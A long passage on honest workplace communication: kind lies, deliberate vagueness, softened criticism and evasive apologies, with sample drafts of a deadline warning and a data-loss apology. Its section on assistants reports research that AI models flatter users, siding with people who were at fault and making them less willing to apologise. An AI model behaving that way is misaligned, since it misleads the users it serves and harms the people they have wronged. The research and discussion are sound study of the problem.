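In Levine and Schweitzer's game, everyone could see that a dollar was better than nothing. At work, what would be good for someone is rarely so clear. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic lies*, studied lies that are meant to help but require the liar to assume what the other person would want. For example, an employee might overpraise a colleague's presentation to protect his feelings, when the colleague would rather hear the truth and improve.

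In the first of seven studies, 192 participants received a message about a coin flip from a sender (in fact a computer), then learned whether it was a lie and how it affected their prize. Some of the lies got them two lottery tickets instead of one. Participants rated those liars' moral character at 4.5 out of 7, against 4.0 for truth-tellers, a difference just short of statistical significance. Other lies only swapped one gamble for another that people in a pilot study had liked equally well. Those liars scored 3.6, against 4.9 for truth-tellers. A later study traced the dislike to beliefs that the liar didn't mean well, had violated the participant's autonomy, and had misjudged what the participant wanted.

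People resented being lied to even when they got what they wanted. Lupoli and colleagues asked 223 people in advance whether they would prefer $10 at once or $30 in three months. Even those who then got their preferred prize were less satisfied if it came through a lie. Explaining the lie helped only a little. When liars added a note saying they were trying to get the outcome they thought the participant would want, their character rating rose from 4.3 to 4.7, but participants took away just as much of the liars' bonus. Chicago Booth's *Why We Should Teach People How to Lie* slightly overstates the result when it reports that such pleas didn't improve the liar's moral standing.

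The stakes were tiny and the coin flips artificial, so the exact ratings have little bearing on an office, but the distinction is still useful. A manager who tells an assistant "he'd be crushed if I put it like that" is guessing at what the engineer wants, and the assistant has even less information.

The philosopher Sissela Bok raised a broader objection in *Lying* (1978). She asks readers to consider a lie from the position of the person deceived, who loses the chance to make an informed choice. Liars tend to notice the good that one lie will do and overlook its wider harm. When referees inflate their references, for instance, readers learn to discount ordinary praise, which hurts candidates whose referees are honest. Bok doesn't rule out every lie, but asks whether the liar could justify it in public to reasonable people. A manager could probably defend saying "you got through it fine"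 after a shaky talk, but would find it much harder to defend letting a man lose his job to avoid upsetting him.

### Deliberate ambiguity

The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg defended vagueness in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), arguing that people want more from a message than clarity. A vague goal such as "put customers first" lets departments that disagree about the details work together and change their plans later without anyone having to back down. Ambiguity also protects relationships, since people can hint at a disagreement and then drop it. But it protects people in privileged positions too, because they can deny whichever meaning turns out badly.

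The managers in Jackall's *Moral Mazes* spoke indirectly for more defensive reasons, chiefly to avoid blame. Everyone understood that what a manager said was provisional. Jackall didn't see most of this as deceit, because experienced, "maze-bright" managers understood what was meant. In appraisals, for example, "exceptionally well qualified" might mean that someone hadn't yet made a major blunder. Jenkins and Delbridge (2016), who studied lying at work, point out that Jackall's study never explicitly mentions workplace deception, and take this as a sign of how often such deception passes without comment.

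Jackall's account works as a defence only if the recipient knows the code, and an engineer in his second job may not.

Ambiguity helps both people when both can see it and either can clear it up before anything depends on it. Two team leads who agree to "make reliability a priority" can settle the details next month. A manager who suspects an engineer is ill can write "I'd like to hear how things have been going for you", which lets the engineer decide how much to say.

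Vague wording serves only the sender when a misreading would hurt the recipient and the sender can decide later what the message meant. "Delivery is something we should all keep an eye on" has this problem. The manager can produce the email as proof of a warning if the engineer misses the deadline on the 14th, or call it a general remark if the engineer complains about being threatened.

### Three questions for a draft

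A sender or an assistant can check a finished draft by asking:

1. What will the recipient believe after reading it?
2. Can they recover the core content and act on it?
3. Would they object if they learned what the sender left out and why?

Asking what the recipient will believe can catch a palter, a misleading message made of true statements, which would pass a check of each sentence's truth. Readers will interpret a message differently, so the sender should take the most hopeful plausible reading seriously. If the recipient will believe something false about the core content and the sender wants them to, the draft is deceptive, even if the motive is kind. If the sender doesn't want the recipient to believe it, the draft contains a mistake that the sender needs to fix.

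A draft can also be evasive without giving the engineer a false belief, if it tells him nothing he can use. Whether he can recover the core content in time is therefore a separate question from whether the draft misleads him. If he works out the hint only on the 15th, he has recovered that content too late.

The question about objections borrows from Bok's idea of public justification, and it matters most when the sender has left something out for the recipient's own good. One way to answer it is to imagine the recipient reading the sender's instructions to the assistant alongside the email. The sender would be embarrassed if the recipient saw "Word it so he doesn't realise how serious this is", but not "Make it clear but kind". The sender shouldn't be the only judge, because the palterers in the land negotiation considered themselves much more honest than the sellers considered them. An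 objection is a good reason to look at the draft again, but it doesn't prove deceit, since people also object to decisions they simply dislike.

*When Is It OK to Tell a Well-Meaning Lie?* (Greenberg, Levine and Lupoli, 2018) gives somewhat different advice to people considering a kind lie. It suggests asking whether the person will really be better off in the long run, checking what they need from you, and making sure they know you have their interests at heart. Checking what they need is the most useful, because you get their answer instead of guessing. Reassurance about motives looks weaker, because the liars' notes did little to reduce the punishment.

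### Hard cases

Sometimes the sender has a reason they must keep confidential. Suppose the 14th matters because the company is about to be sold, and the manager can't say so. They can write, "There are reasons I can't go into, but this date is firm." The engineer then knows what he has to do and that something is being left out, and he would probably accept the explanation if he heard it later. Inventing an impatient client would be a lie. The case is harder when the secret is core content, for instance if the buyer will close the engineer's team whatever he delivers. No draft that keeps that secret can pass the question about recovery. The manager can at least avoid making things worse by not promising the engineer that his job will be safe if he meets the deadline.

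Lawyers may advise the team lead who deleted the client's data to say as little as possible, usually because they worry about admitting fault. The client can begin rebuilding its files without an admission, but it needs to know which files are gone, since when, and whether to expect them back. The team lead could give those facts and add, "I can't discuss the cause at this stage." Saying "we are still investigating the cause" would be a lie if the team already knew it. Some laws also require notice of lost data, so a lawyer should see the draft before the team lead removes anything from it.

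In some workplaces and cultures, an indirect phrase is the normal way to deliver a serious message. If everyone in an office understands "this may need some further thought" as a refusal, it is one, and a blunter version might offend without being any clearer. The test allows for this because it depends on what the recipient will understand, not on how direct the wording is. An assistant that guesses the convention from a name or a country can easily get it wrong, and offices with staff from several places may have no shared convention at all. A sensible compromise is to keep the indirect phrasing but include a concrete fact that is hard to misread, such as a date or a test result.

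Finally, a recipient may have asked not to be told something. Lupoli describes an experiment in which 388 people read about lies from a friend, a coworker and a doctor. They rated the liar's character at 4.5 out of 7 when the liar knew what they wanted and 4.0 when the liar was guessing. In one story, a friend said her favourite dish at a restaurant was a salad when it was really the cheeseburger, and readers minded less if they had told her they wanted to avoid temptation. So a request matters, and staying silent respects it better than lying. But the request covers only what the person had in mind, so an engineer who says he'd rather not hear how he ranks against his colleagues hasn't agreed to lose his job without warning.

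A recipient who asks not to hear about problems gives up only their own interest in knowing. If a director tells an engineer, "I don't want to hear about problems before launch," and a restore test fails, the engineer still has to tell someone who can delay the launch, because the customers whose data is at risk never agreed to have the problem withheld.

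## Critical feedback

Critical feedback tells someone what is wrong with their work so that they can change it. Managers often make it sound more favourable than their real opinion, which researchers call feedback inflation. Recent experiments suggest that many of these managers believe they have been clear, whereas the usual explanation had been that they inflated feedback on purpose, to spare the employee's feelings or avoid a scene.

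### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, from keeping "mum about undesirable messages". A messenger may hesitate for reasons other than the news itself, such as fear of the recipient's anger. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed their experiment to exclude such reasons, including past dealings with the recipient and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message.

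People hold back bad news even from strangers. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. When the message was important, people returned more of the good-news cards than of the bad-news ones, except in Madrid. The finders didn't know the recipient, so awkwardness about facing them can't fully explain the result.

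Email does not seem to make people more willing to deliver bad news either. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text or by email. In all three channels, they were more reluctant to share bad news than good news, and the pattern fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern about appearances. This is in tension with Yoon's model of polite speech, which gave a large weight to self-presentation. Both motives are probably real, and their relative importance may depend on whether people are judging a poem or delivering bad news.

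In *Just Letting You Know*, Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested people's reluctance to give feedback by having a researcher hand out surveys on a campus with lipstick, chocolate or red marker on her face. Of the 155 people who said they had noticed, four told her. When the others explained why they hadn't, 40% of their comments were about her feelings and 37% were about themselves, for example not wanting to seem rude. Only 3% of the comments mentioned that telling her might have helped.

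### Managers who think they were clear

A manager who overcomes this reluctance and delivers the criticism can still fail to get it across. *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* (Schaerer, Kern and colleagues, 2018) attributes this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of their thinking others can see. People are similarly overconfident that their tone comes across in email, but here managers overestimate how clearly they have conveyed the severity of the criticism.

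*Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it?* (Schaerer and Swaab, 2019) describes a study at a multinational nonprofit in which 566 employees rated how well they had done in a recent appraisal, and 173 managers guessed what the employees would say. The employees thought the feedback was more positive than the managers expected them to, and the gap grew as the feedback got worse.

Schaerer and colleagues traced the gap to the managers' indirect wording. A further study found that employees' bias in their own favor didn't cause it. The researchers ran six studies with 1,883 people. In a pooled analysis that included 11 of their unpublished studies, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations, which is moderate. Including the unpublished work matters because researchers tend to publish only the studies that succeed.

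The remedies were simple. In one experiment, 117 MBA students played managers and reviewed "employees" recruited online, using data on each one's scores. The researchers warned some managers beforehand that the employees were unlikely to see the evaluation as the managers did, and in that group the gap disappeared. It also disappeared in another study when the employee asked for feedback "as accurately as possible". In a third, managers communicated more accurately when they could earn $10 if the employee correctly estimated their own rating.

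These results suggest that many managers can be clear once they realise they haven't been. But the MBA students didn't have to work with the employee the next day, so they probably feared a confrontation less than a real manager would. Macquarie University's *Your annual review isn't helping* reports on a research review which found that managers overrate people in formal appraisals because the setting raises the risk of conflict. A real manager may be both reluctant to criticise and overconfident that the criticism was clear.

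INSEAD Knowledge's *How managers self-sabotage when giving negative feedback*, by two of the researchers, gives an example much like the deadline warning. A manager who is frustrated with an employee for repeatedly missing deadlines tells him she is pleased with his progress but would like him to work on his time management. She believes she has told him that his lateness is hurting the department and that deadlines aren't optional. He concludes that he is doing fine apart from a few minor issues.

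### What recipients want

Managers also underestimate how much people want to hear criticism. Abi-Esber and colleagues asked 721 people who had recently worked full-time to imagine problems at work, such as repeated errors in reports or emails that sound rude. Those who imagined noticing the problem in a colleague rated the colleague's wish to be told at 6.2 out of 10, while those who imagined having the problem rated their own wish at 7.7. The gap was wider for more serious problems (5.3 against 7.6) than for less serious ones like a sweat stain (7.0 against 7.8), and it was no smaller between close friends.

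In another experiment, people recalled a time when someone had done something badly without realising it and nobody had told them. Observers rated the other person's wish to know at 4.2, while people who had been in that position rated their own at 7.8. The observers' estimate rose to 5.8 when they first imagined making the mistake themselves, but only to 5.1 when they imagined somebody else delivering the feedback. Writing the email for the manager relieves some of the discomfort, but this result suggests that an assistant would help more by asking, "What would you want to know if you were him?"

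People who want feedback can still find it uncomfortable to hear. When people recalled real feedback, givers underestimated the recipient's discomfort, although in most of the other experiments they overestimated it. The feedback also concerned problems that the recipient didn't know about and could fix. The engineer knows he has missed three deadlines, so the findings apply best to telling him that his job is at risk, which he may not know.

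Francesca Gino, whose misconduct case came up in connection with paltering, is one of the paper's four authors. The paper credits her with a supporting role in the concept and writing, and credits others with the investigation and analysis.

In one experiment in *You can handle the truth*, Levine and Cohen (2018) asked participants to be completely honest with everyone in their lives for three days. In others, participants discussed personal and potentially difficult questions with someone close to them, or gave that person negative feedback. UChicago News' *People can afford to be more honest than they think* reports that in every experiment, honesty was more pleasant and brought people closer to others than they had expected.

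That is encouraging, but friends and partners usually have goodwill toward each other, and they can't fire each other. An engineer reading a warning from someone who can fire him may well react worse. The evidence supports being honest more often than people are inclined to be, but it doesn't show that every honest message will be well received.

### Who gets the softened version

Some people receive more inflated feedback than others. *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020) describes two studies by Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas. In one, participants privately graded two poor essays, knowing the writers only by their initials. They then learned that the writers were named Andrew and Sarah, and gave each a grade and comments over chat. They raised Sarah's grade by nearly a full letter, while Andrew's did not change significantly. The design is persuasive because each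 participant's private grade shows what they thought of the work.

In the other study, participants read a manager's harsh private assessment of an employee and then the feedback the manager gave. When that feedback was kind but untrue, participants overwhelmingly guessed that the employee was a woman.

Leah Sheppard and colleagues later found a similar pattern, according to PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback*. They asked 486 people to choose the most honest of six statements about an employee whose gender they didn't know. A week later, the participants chose a statement to give to a man or a woman with the same record, and they inflated it more for the woman. Those under more social pressure not to seem prejudiced felt more protective towards her, which led to more inflation. They had some reason to worry about seeming prejudiced,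 because in a supplementary study readers were more likely to attribute criticism to the manager's prejudice when the employee was a woman.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Why Managers are Kinder to Women in Workplace Reviews* instead attributes kinder feedback for women to a stereotype of women as warmer. Supervisors, colleagues and others who assessed 423 MBA students said they put more weight on kindness for women but no less on candor. Their comments to women were more positive in tone, though they didn't report being more positive. Follow-up experiments found no sign that fear of seeming prejudiced caused the difference. The evidence that women receive kinder feedback is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation.

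Some of the evidence is weaker. *The Signals We Give* (2026), a preregistered study, found that advisers withheld a good deal of both positive and negative feedback. It found only "suggestive" evidence that they were especially likely to keep bad news from women, and only when the original information was vague and the recipient couldn't use it.

Company records are harder to interpret. In *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, Kristal, Bohnet and Hauser found that managers at a multinational company generally rated White women higher than men, and people of colour lower than White employees. Without an independent measure of performance, nobody can tell how much of either gap comes from inflated ratings. Earlier research that Jampol and Zayas build on found that reviewers wrote more warmly about women but gave them lower numerical scores, so friendly comments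 don't mean that a woman is being favoured.

A manager can check for this bias by writing down the facts and consequences before thinking about tone, and asking whether they would send the same ones to Andrew.

### Does feedback improve performance?

Delivering criticism better matters little if criticism doesn't help. The best-known test of whether it does is a 1996 meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* pooled the results of earlier studies, covering 607 effects and 23,663 observations, and found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person who gets feedback does better than about 66% of those who don't.

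But more than a third of the effects were negative, meaning that people did worse after the feedback. Chance alone couldn't account for that, and neither could the difference between good and bad news, since information about success and failure had similar effects on average. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps when it directs people's attention to the task and how to do it, and helps less as their attention moves to themselves. "The billing fix was a week late" keeps the engineer thinking about the fix, whereas "you've become unreliable" makes him think about his reputation.

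In *Performance feedback*, Heine et al. (2025) reviewed 173 studies and concluded that positive feedback consistently improves performance, while negative feedback does so only under the right conditions, such as a good relationship with the supervisor. They also found that too little research specifies whether feedback was positive or negative, so their disagreement with Kluger and DeNisi remains unresolved.

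The average advantage of praise may not matter much to a manager with bad news. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that criticism lowered people's intrinsic motivation (their interest in the work for its own sake) and sense of competence compared with praise, but much less compared with neutral feedback or none. The manager can't honestly praise the engineer for meeting deadlines he missed, so the realistic alternatives to criticism are a vague email or silence. Criticism seems to lower motivation much less when compared with those.

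Who gives the feedback also matters. *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing* (Zyberaj, 2026) pooled 24 studies of feedback from supervisors. The supervisor's credibility and the quality of the feedback were consistently associated with how employees processed it, such as whether they accepted it and wanted to act on it. These associations don't establish causation, and people may also find a supervisor more credible because they agree with the criticism.

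### The praise sandwich

Many managers learn to put criticism between two compliments, a technique called the praise sandwich. The first compliment is supposed to make the reader less defensive, and the second to leave them feeling better.

Abi-Esber and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a public-speaking contest with a $50 prize. In each of 102 pairs, one student gave a practice speech, the other commented on it, and the speaker then gave a final version. The commenters made about ten points each, more than half of them praise. In the 88 pairs with usable recordings, speakers tended to improve more when they received more constructive points, which told them what to do differently, though the correlation was modest (0.23). The number of compliments had no significant relationship with improvement.

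This is weaker support for constructive criticism than it looks, because worse practice speeches attracted more constructive comments and also had more room to improve. Some of those speakers might have improved as much without the comments. The contest also didn't compare placing criticism between compliments with other arrangements. It gives no reason to think that extra compliments would make the engineer meet his next deadline, though they might make the email easier to read.

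The greater danger is that the compliments change how the engineer understands the email. If it opens with "your work has been fantastic" and ends with "keep it up", he can reasonably treat the criticism in between as minor. In the INSEAD example, a single compliment from the manager had this effect. Praise does less harm when it is specific and fits with the criticism. If the engineer reads "Your code is good when it arrives", he can see that he needs to change only when he delivers his code, not how he writes it.

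### Where bluntness harms

None of this justifies harshness. Abi-Esber and colleagues cite earlier research in which critical feedback made people defensive and led them to see the giver as indifferent, biased or hostile. Schaerer and Swaab, who want managers to be clearer, also warn that overly harsh evaluations could hurt employees' well-being and drive them to leave. Le and Chopik report that honest feedback in organisations strengthens relationships and helps people grow, especially when the giver makes it easier to take in.

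Copying the team in on criticism of the engineer's work does harm for the same reason as calling the work "a disgrace". Both humiliate him without adding anything he can use.

There is also an economic argument against full honesty. In an analysis described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Iván Marinovic used game theory to argue that honest performance reviews raise a company's costs because they make employees' effort more volatile. That could justify not telling everyone their exact rank each year, but it is a poor reason to hide a threat of dismissal, because the argument concerns the company's profits and the engineer has his own interest in keeping his job.

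### The deadline warning in two drafts

The engineer, here called Tom, has missed three deadlines. The manager asks an assistant for a diplomatic email and gets this:

> Hi Tom,
>
> Thank you for all your hard work this quarter. Your designs are fantastic and the whole team enjoys working with you. I know timelines have been a bit challenging lately, and I'd love to explore how we can strengthen delivery going forward. There's a real possibility that this will come up in future planning conversations, so it's something to keep an eye on.
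>
> Let's catch up soon. Keep up the great work!

Tom could read this twice without learning that he might lose his job. A clear and kind version would be:

> Hi Tom,
>
> You've missed three deadlines: the login update on 3 September, the billing fix on 17 September and the search release on 1 October. If you miss the next one, you could lose your job. I'm telling you now because I want you to stay and there is still time to change this.
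>
> I need the payments release finished and tested by the end of 14 October. Your code has been good, but it has been late. If anything looks likely to delay you, tell me by the 9th so that I can move other work or find someone to help.
>
> We'll meet on 15 October to review the release and discuss what happens next.
>
> I know this is hard to read. Can we talk this afternoon? I'd like to hear what got in the way and how you plan to make the 14th.

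| Evasive draft | Clear draft | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Timelines have been a bit challenging" | Names three pieces of work and their dates | Tom can check the facts and can't mistake them for a remark about the whole team |
| "A real possibility that this will come up" | "You could lose your job" | States the consequence; Schaerer and Swaab note that people take "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80% |
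| "Explore how we can strengthen delivery" | Asks for the payments release, finished and tested, by 14 October | Tom knows what to do, and both can tell whether he has done it |
| "Catch up soon" | Sets a review for 15 October | Tom knows when the manager will judge the result |
| "Fantastic" designs and "great work" | "Your code has been good when it arrived" | The praise shows what he needn't change, and no longer contradicts the warning |
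| Doesn't ask Tom anything | Asks what got in the way and how he plans to make the 14th | The manager may not know the cause, and Tom's answer will show whether he understood |

The clear draft isn't cold, because the manager tells Tom that they want him to stay, offers help and acknowledges that the email is hard to read. Schaerer and Swaab advise managers to ask employees to paraphrase what they have heard. Asking Tom for his plan serves much the same purpose and sounds less like a test.

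The draft puts the warning in the first paragraph because Tom might skim the email between meetings. A manager who finds that too abrupt could open with "I want you to stay on this team, and I'm worried about your job", which is gentler but still warns him. Talking to him first and sending the email afterwards as a record would often be even better.

"Could" is still a hedge, but an accurate one, because nobody has yet decided what will happen if Tom misses the date. If the manager has already decided to begin dismissal in that case, the sentence should say so. The draft also doesn't promise that one on-time delivery will make his job safe, because the manager may not be able to keep that promise. Human resources should check both points before the email goes out.

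An assistant can't supply the dates or the consequence. If the manager types only "write something diplomatic to Tom about deadlines", the assistant has to find out whether Tom's job is at risk. Otherwise it would be inventing a threat if it included one, and might be helping the manager evade the issue if it didn't. The manager also has to mean the kind parts. If the company is going to dismiss Tom whatever he delivers, "there is still time to change this" is a lie and must be cut.

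## Apologies

When a team lead apologises to a client for deleting its data, softening the apology mostly protects the team lead, however considerate the wording sounds, because an apology threatens the sender's own image. The email doesn't criticise the client, so the client has little use for softening.

### The parts of an apology

The Fisher College of Business at Ohio State University lists six components of an effective apology. The examples are invented and based on the data deletion.

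| Component | What the team lead might write |
|---|---|
| Regret | "I'm sorry." |
| Explanation | "We ran a clean-up command in the wrong account." |
| Responsibility | "This was our mistake." |
| Repentance (a declaration that it won't happen again) | "We won't delete anything in your account again without a second check." |
| Offer of repair | "We'll restore the folder tonight." |
| Request for forgiveness | "I hope you can forgive us." |

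In *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016) tested how much each component of an apology matters. They showed people the components singly and in combination, both as definitions and within a story about someone who had broken another person's trust. Apologies with more components worked better, but some components mattered more than others. The three most important were responsibility, explanation and the offer of repair, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Effective Apologies Include Six Elements*.

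Apologies also worked better after a failure of competence than after a failure of integrity. Deleting a folder by accident is a failure of competence, but if the team lead hides the cause and the client finds out, the client will probably start to see the incident as a failure of integrity.

These results may overstate what an apology can do, because the participants judged a story. The Association for Psychological Science also describes work by De Cremer and colleagues, who found that people react less positively to an apology than they expect to. A client with missing files may be less forgiving than someone imagining the situation.

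The six components also leave out much of what the client needs. A team lead could include all of them without saying which files are gone or whether to start rebuilding them tonight. *Organizational and Supervisory Apology Effectiveness* (Bisel and Messersmith, 2012) comes closer with a four-part model for workplaces: an account of the offence, regret, a promise not to repeat it, and an offer to make amends. The account is meant to give both sides a shared understanding of what happened. In one of the paper's experiments, people trained in the model wrote more effective apologies, so a good structure seems to help. An assistant can supply that structure, but it has to get the account from the sender.

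### Wording that removes responsibility

*Apologies and Law* (Robbennolt, 2024), a review by a legal scholar and psychologist, describes several ways apologies fall short. Some contain hedges or excuses ("I'm sorry, but..."). Others are conditional ("I'm sorry if..."), shift the problem to the recipient ("I'm sorry that you are having a problem"), or are too vague to show that the sender understands what they did.

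In the data-deletion email, "Mistakes were made" leaves out who made them, so the client may waste an evening questioning its own staff. "We apologise if anyone was affected" makes the harm sound doubtful, even though the team lead has a list of the missing files. "I'm sorry you're having trouble finding your invoices" is worse, because it suggests the invoices are still there.

Explanations are trickier. They were among the three strongest components in Lewicki's research, but the sociologist Nicholas Tavuchis, cited by Bisel and Messersmith, advises people to leave them out along with excuses. Both positions make sense if explanations can serve different purposes. "We ran the command without checking which account we were in" tells the client what went wrong and lets it judge whether the proposed fix would prevent a repeat. "Systems of this size are complex" identifies no specific cause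 and treats the deletion as bad luck. A sender can test an explanation by asking whether it clarifies their part in the error or plays it down.

Leaving out the person responsible can sometimes reduce blame. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky compared descriptions of accidents that named an agent (like "she deleted the files") with descriptions that didn't (like "the files got deleted"). Readers assigned more blame and higher damages when the description named an agent. But the effect seems unreliable. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, tested further scenarios and found an effect on blame in only some of them and no effect on punishment in any. The readers in this research were also judging other people's accidents. A client who has lost its own files has more reason to notice that the email doesn't say who deleted them.

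A poor apology can be worse than an incomplete one. Researchers call an apology partial if it expresses sympathy without accepting responsibility, and full if it does both. The Jury Expert (2015), a publication about trials, separates both kinds from failed apologies, which add an excuse or deflect blame, and so make jurors angrier. Robbennolt's review finds that fuller apologies get better reactions and that an inadequate one can make things worse. For example, "I'm sorry about the disruption" is incomplete but harmless, whereas "I'm sorry if you feel let down, but no system is perfect" invites an argument.

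### Why people avoid full apologies

In *The Psychology of Offering an Apology*, Schumann (2018) calls full apologies "extremely effective" at bringing people back together. Yet people who have hurt someone often give a perfunctory apology, become defensive or say nothing. One barrier Schumann proposes is low concern for the victim or the relationship, which seems unlikely for a team lead who could lose the client.

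The threat to their self-image is a more plausible reason. Mindful's *Why Is It So Hard to Apologize?* reports a 2012 study in which people who withheld an apology had higher self-esteem and a greater sense of control than people who apologised. The researchers had told each group what to do, so the difference didn't arise because confident people apologise less. *Self-Protection Predicts Lower Willingness to Apologize* (2021) cites earlier research finding that people are less willing to apologise to someone angry and unforgiving. This is a problem because the clients with the most reason to be angry often most need a full account.

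The Association for Psychological Science's *Why ‘Sorry’ Seems to Be the Hardest Word* describes a 2014 study in which people who first wrote about why their values mattered to them gave fuller and less defensive apologies. Few team leads will do this exercise while a client is waiting, but the result suggests that many people who write evasive apologies could write better ones if they felt less threatened.

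### Flattering assistants and the willingness to apologise

An assistant can make a defensive sender more defensive by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts where the community had answered yes, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. They ran the tests between March and August 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so current assistants may behave differently.

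Two experiments measured the effect on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. Each read either a reply from GPT-4o that took their side or a rewritten version that said they were wrong. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. Those who read the reply that took their side were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

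In the second experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The flattering version lowered willingness to repair the conflict by 10%. This effect is smaller than the one in the first experiment, but it is probably the better guide to ordinary use because these participants knew the other person and remembered what had happened.

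When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, they added an experiment in which 801 people read the replies and were told that either a person or an AI had written them. Flattering replies lowered people's willingness to repair the conflict by 21%, and the supposed author made no significant difference. A warmer tone made no significant difference in the original experiment either, which suggests that the harm comes from telling people they were right and that an assistant can be friendly without causing it.

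The published paper also analysed the messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, which is the closest the research comes to studying how people draft emails. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. In a further analysis, the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which might explain the effect. The researchers describe both analyses as exploratory.

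All these figures compare flattery with criticism, because the experiments had no neutral condition. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The participants were all in the US, and the disputes were personal, with no contract or employer involved. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they reconciled.

The paper drew a reply in *Science* from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who objected that online commenters may be a poor standard of comparison, since people also flatter each other in real life (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). This is a fair criticism of the claim that models are more sycophantic than humans, but it doesn't affect the experiments, which compared two kinds of AI reply. Cheng and colleagues agreed in their response, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic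 AI*, that no single standard fits, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

That ambiguity matters when a user asks for an apology that admits nothing. The user wants help with the wording and hasn't asked whether they were at fault. But an assistant that writes "we apologise for any inconvenience" without asking any questions has in effect accepted that there is nothing to admit, and has failed to consider the client, much as the flattering replies did. It would do better to ask what happened and what the client has lost.

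An assistant shouldn't push for a confession either. The critical model in the live-chat experiment condemned every user, whatever they had done, and an assistant that did the same would sometimes be wrong. If the client deleted its own files, the team lead can offer sympathy and help, but saying "this was our mistake" would be a lie.

### When an admission has legal costs

A sender may also have a legal reason not to admit fault. *Apology Within a Moral Dialectic* explains that, under traditional rules of evidence, a court can treat an apology that acknowledges fault as an admission.

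Some laws protect apologies, but often less than a sender might hope. California's law prevents "I'm sorry you were hurt" from being used as evidence of liability after an accident, but it doesn't protect "the accident was all my fault". Florida, Texas and Washington made a similar distinction. In 2003 Colorado went further and protected statements of fault, but only those made by health-care providers and their staff. The laws in the other four states cover expressions of sympathy for pain, suffering or death in an accident, so they wouldn't help a team lead who has deleted a client's invoices. Rules differ elsewhere, and an assistant shouldn't reassure anyone that an apology is legally safe.

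Admitting fault can lower the cost of a dispute as well as raise it. Robbennolt surveyed more than 550 people about a hypothetical injury case and found that apologies generally lowered their financial demands, according to the Illinois News Bureau. Robbennolt's later review reports that lawyers, by contrast, aimed for a larger settlement when the other side apologised to the person they represented. A client who has already called a lawyer may therefore use an apology quite differently from one who hasn't.

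Hospitals offer some evidence from real disputes. Some now tell patients about errors, investigate, and offer an apology and compensation when care fell below the accepted standard. According to Robbennolt's review, case studies of these programmes tend to find that claims and legal costs fell or stayed the same. The studies are encouraging but not rigorous, and they can't isolate the effect of an apology because the hospitals also offered money.

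Bisel and Messersmith cite earlier work arguing that admitting fault adds little liability in some situations, including service interruptions and cases where the other side could prove fault anyway. The deletion may well be one of these, since server logs usually record who deleted what. But counsel may know something the team lead doesn't, such as a clause in the company's insurance policy, and an employee generally can't overrule them. The team lead can still ask which sentences are the problem. Counsel may object to "this was our mistake" but not to the list of missing files.

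### The data deletion in two drafts

The team lead asks an assistant for a professional apology to Helen, who runs the client's accounts department, and gets this:

> Dear Helen,
>
> We are reaching out regarding a recent data issue. During routine maintenance, mistakes were made and some records may have been impacted. With systems of this size, issues can occasionally occur. We apologise if this has caused any inconvenience.
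>
> Our team takes data integrity very seriously and is working hard to resolve the matter. Thank you for your patience and understanding.

A full apology would be:

> Dear Helen,
>
> At 4.10 this afternoon we deleted your "Invoices 2026" folder, which held 2,300 invoices. This was our mistake, and I'm sorry.
>
> We have a backup from Sunday night and will restore the folder from it by 9 tomorrow morning. The backup doesn't include the 64 invoices your staff added yesterday and today, and we can't recover those. I've attached a list. If you have copies, please start collecting them tonight, and two of my team will re-enter them for you tomorrow at no charge. Please don't send any payment reminders until I confirm that the folder is complete.
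>
> We were clearing out old test folders and didn't check which account we were in before running the command. From today, a second person has to approve any deletion in a client's account.
>
> I know you're closing October's books this week. You can reach me on my mobile all evening.

| Evasive draft | Full apology | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "A recent data issue" | Names the folder, the number of invoices and the time | Helen doesn't have to search her account to find out what is missing |
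| "Mistakes were made" | "This was our mistake" | She knows that her own staff didn't cause it |
| "Some records may have been impacted" | Separates the invoices the team can restore from the 64 it can't | She can rebuild 64 invoices tonight instead of 2,300 |
| "Issues can occasionally occur" | Says what the team did wrong and what it has changed | She can judge whether a second approval would have prevented the deletion |
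| "If this has caused any inconvenience" | "I'm sorry", and mentions October's books | The harm is certain, and the team lead shows that they understand it |
| "Working hard to resolve the matter" | Gives a time for the restore and offers two people free of charge | She can plan around the offer and complain if the team doesn't keep to it |
| "Thank you for your patience" | Asks her to collect copies and hold the reminders | She learns what to do, and avoids chasing customers who have already paid |

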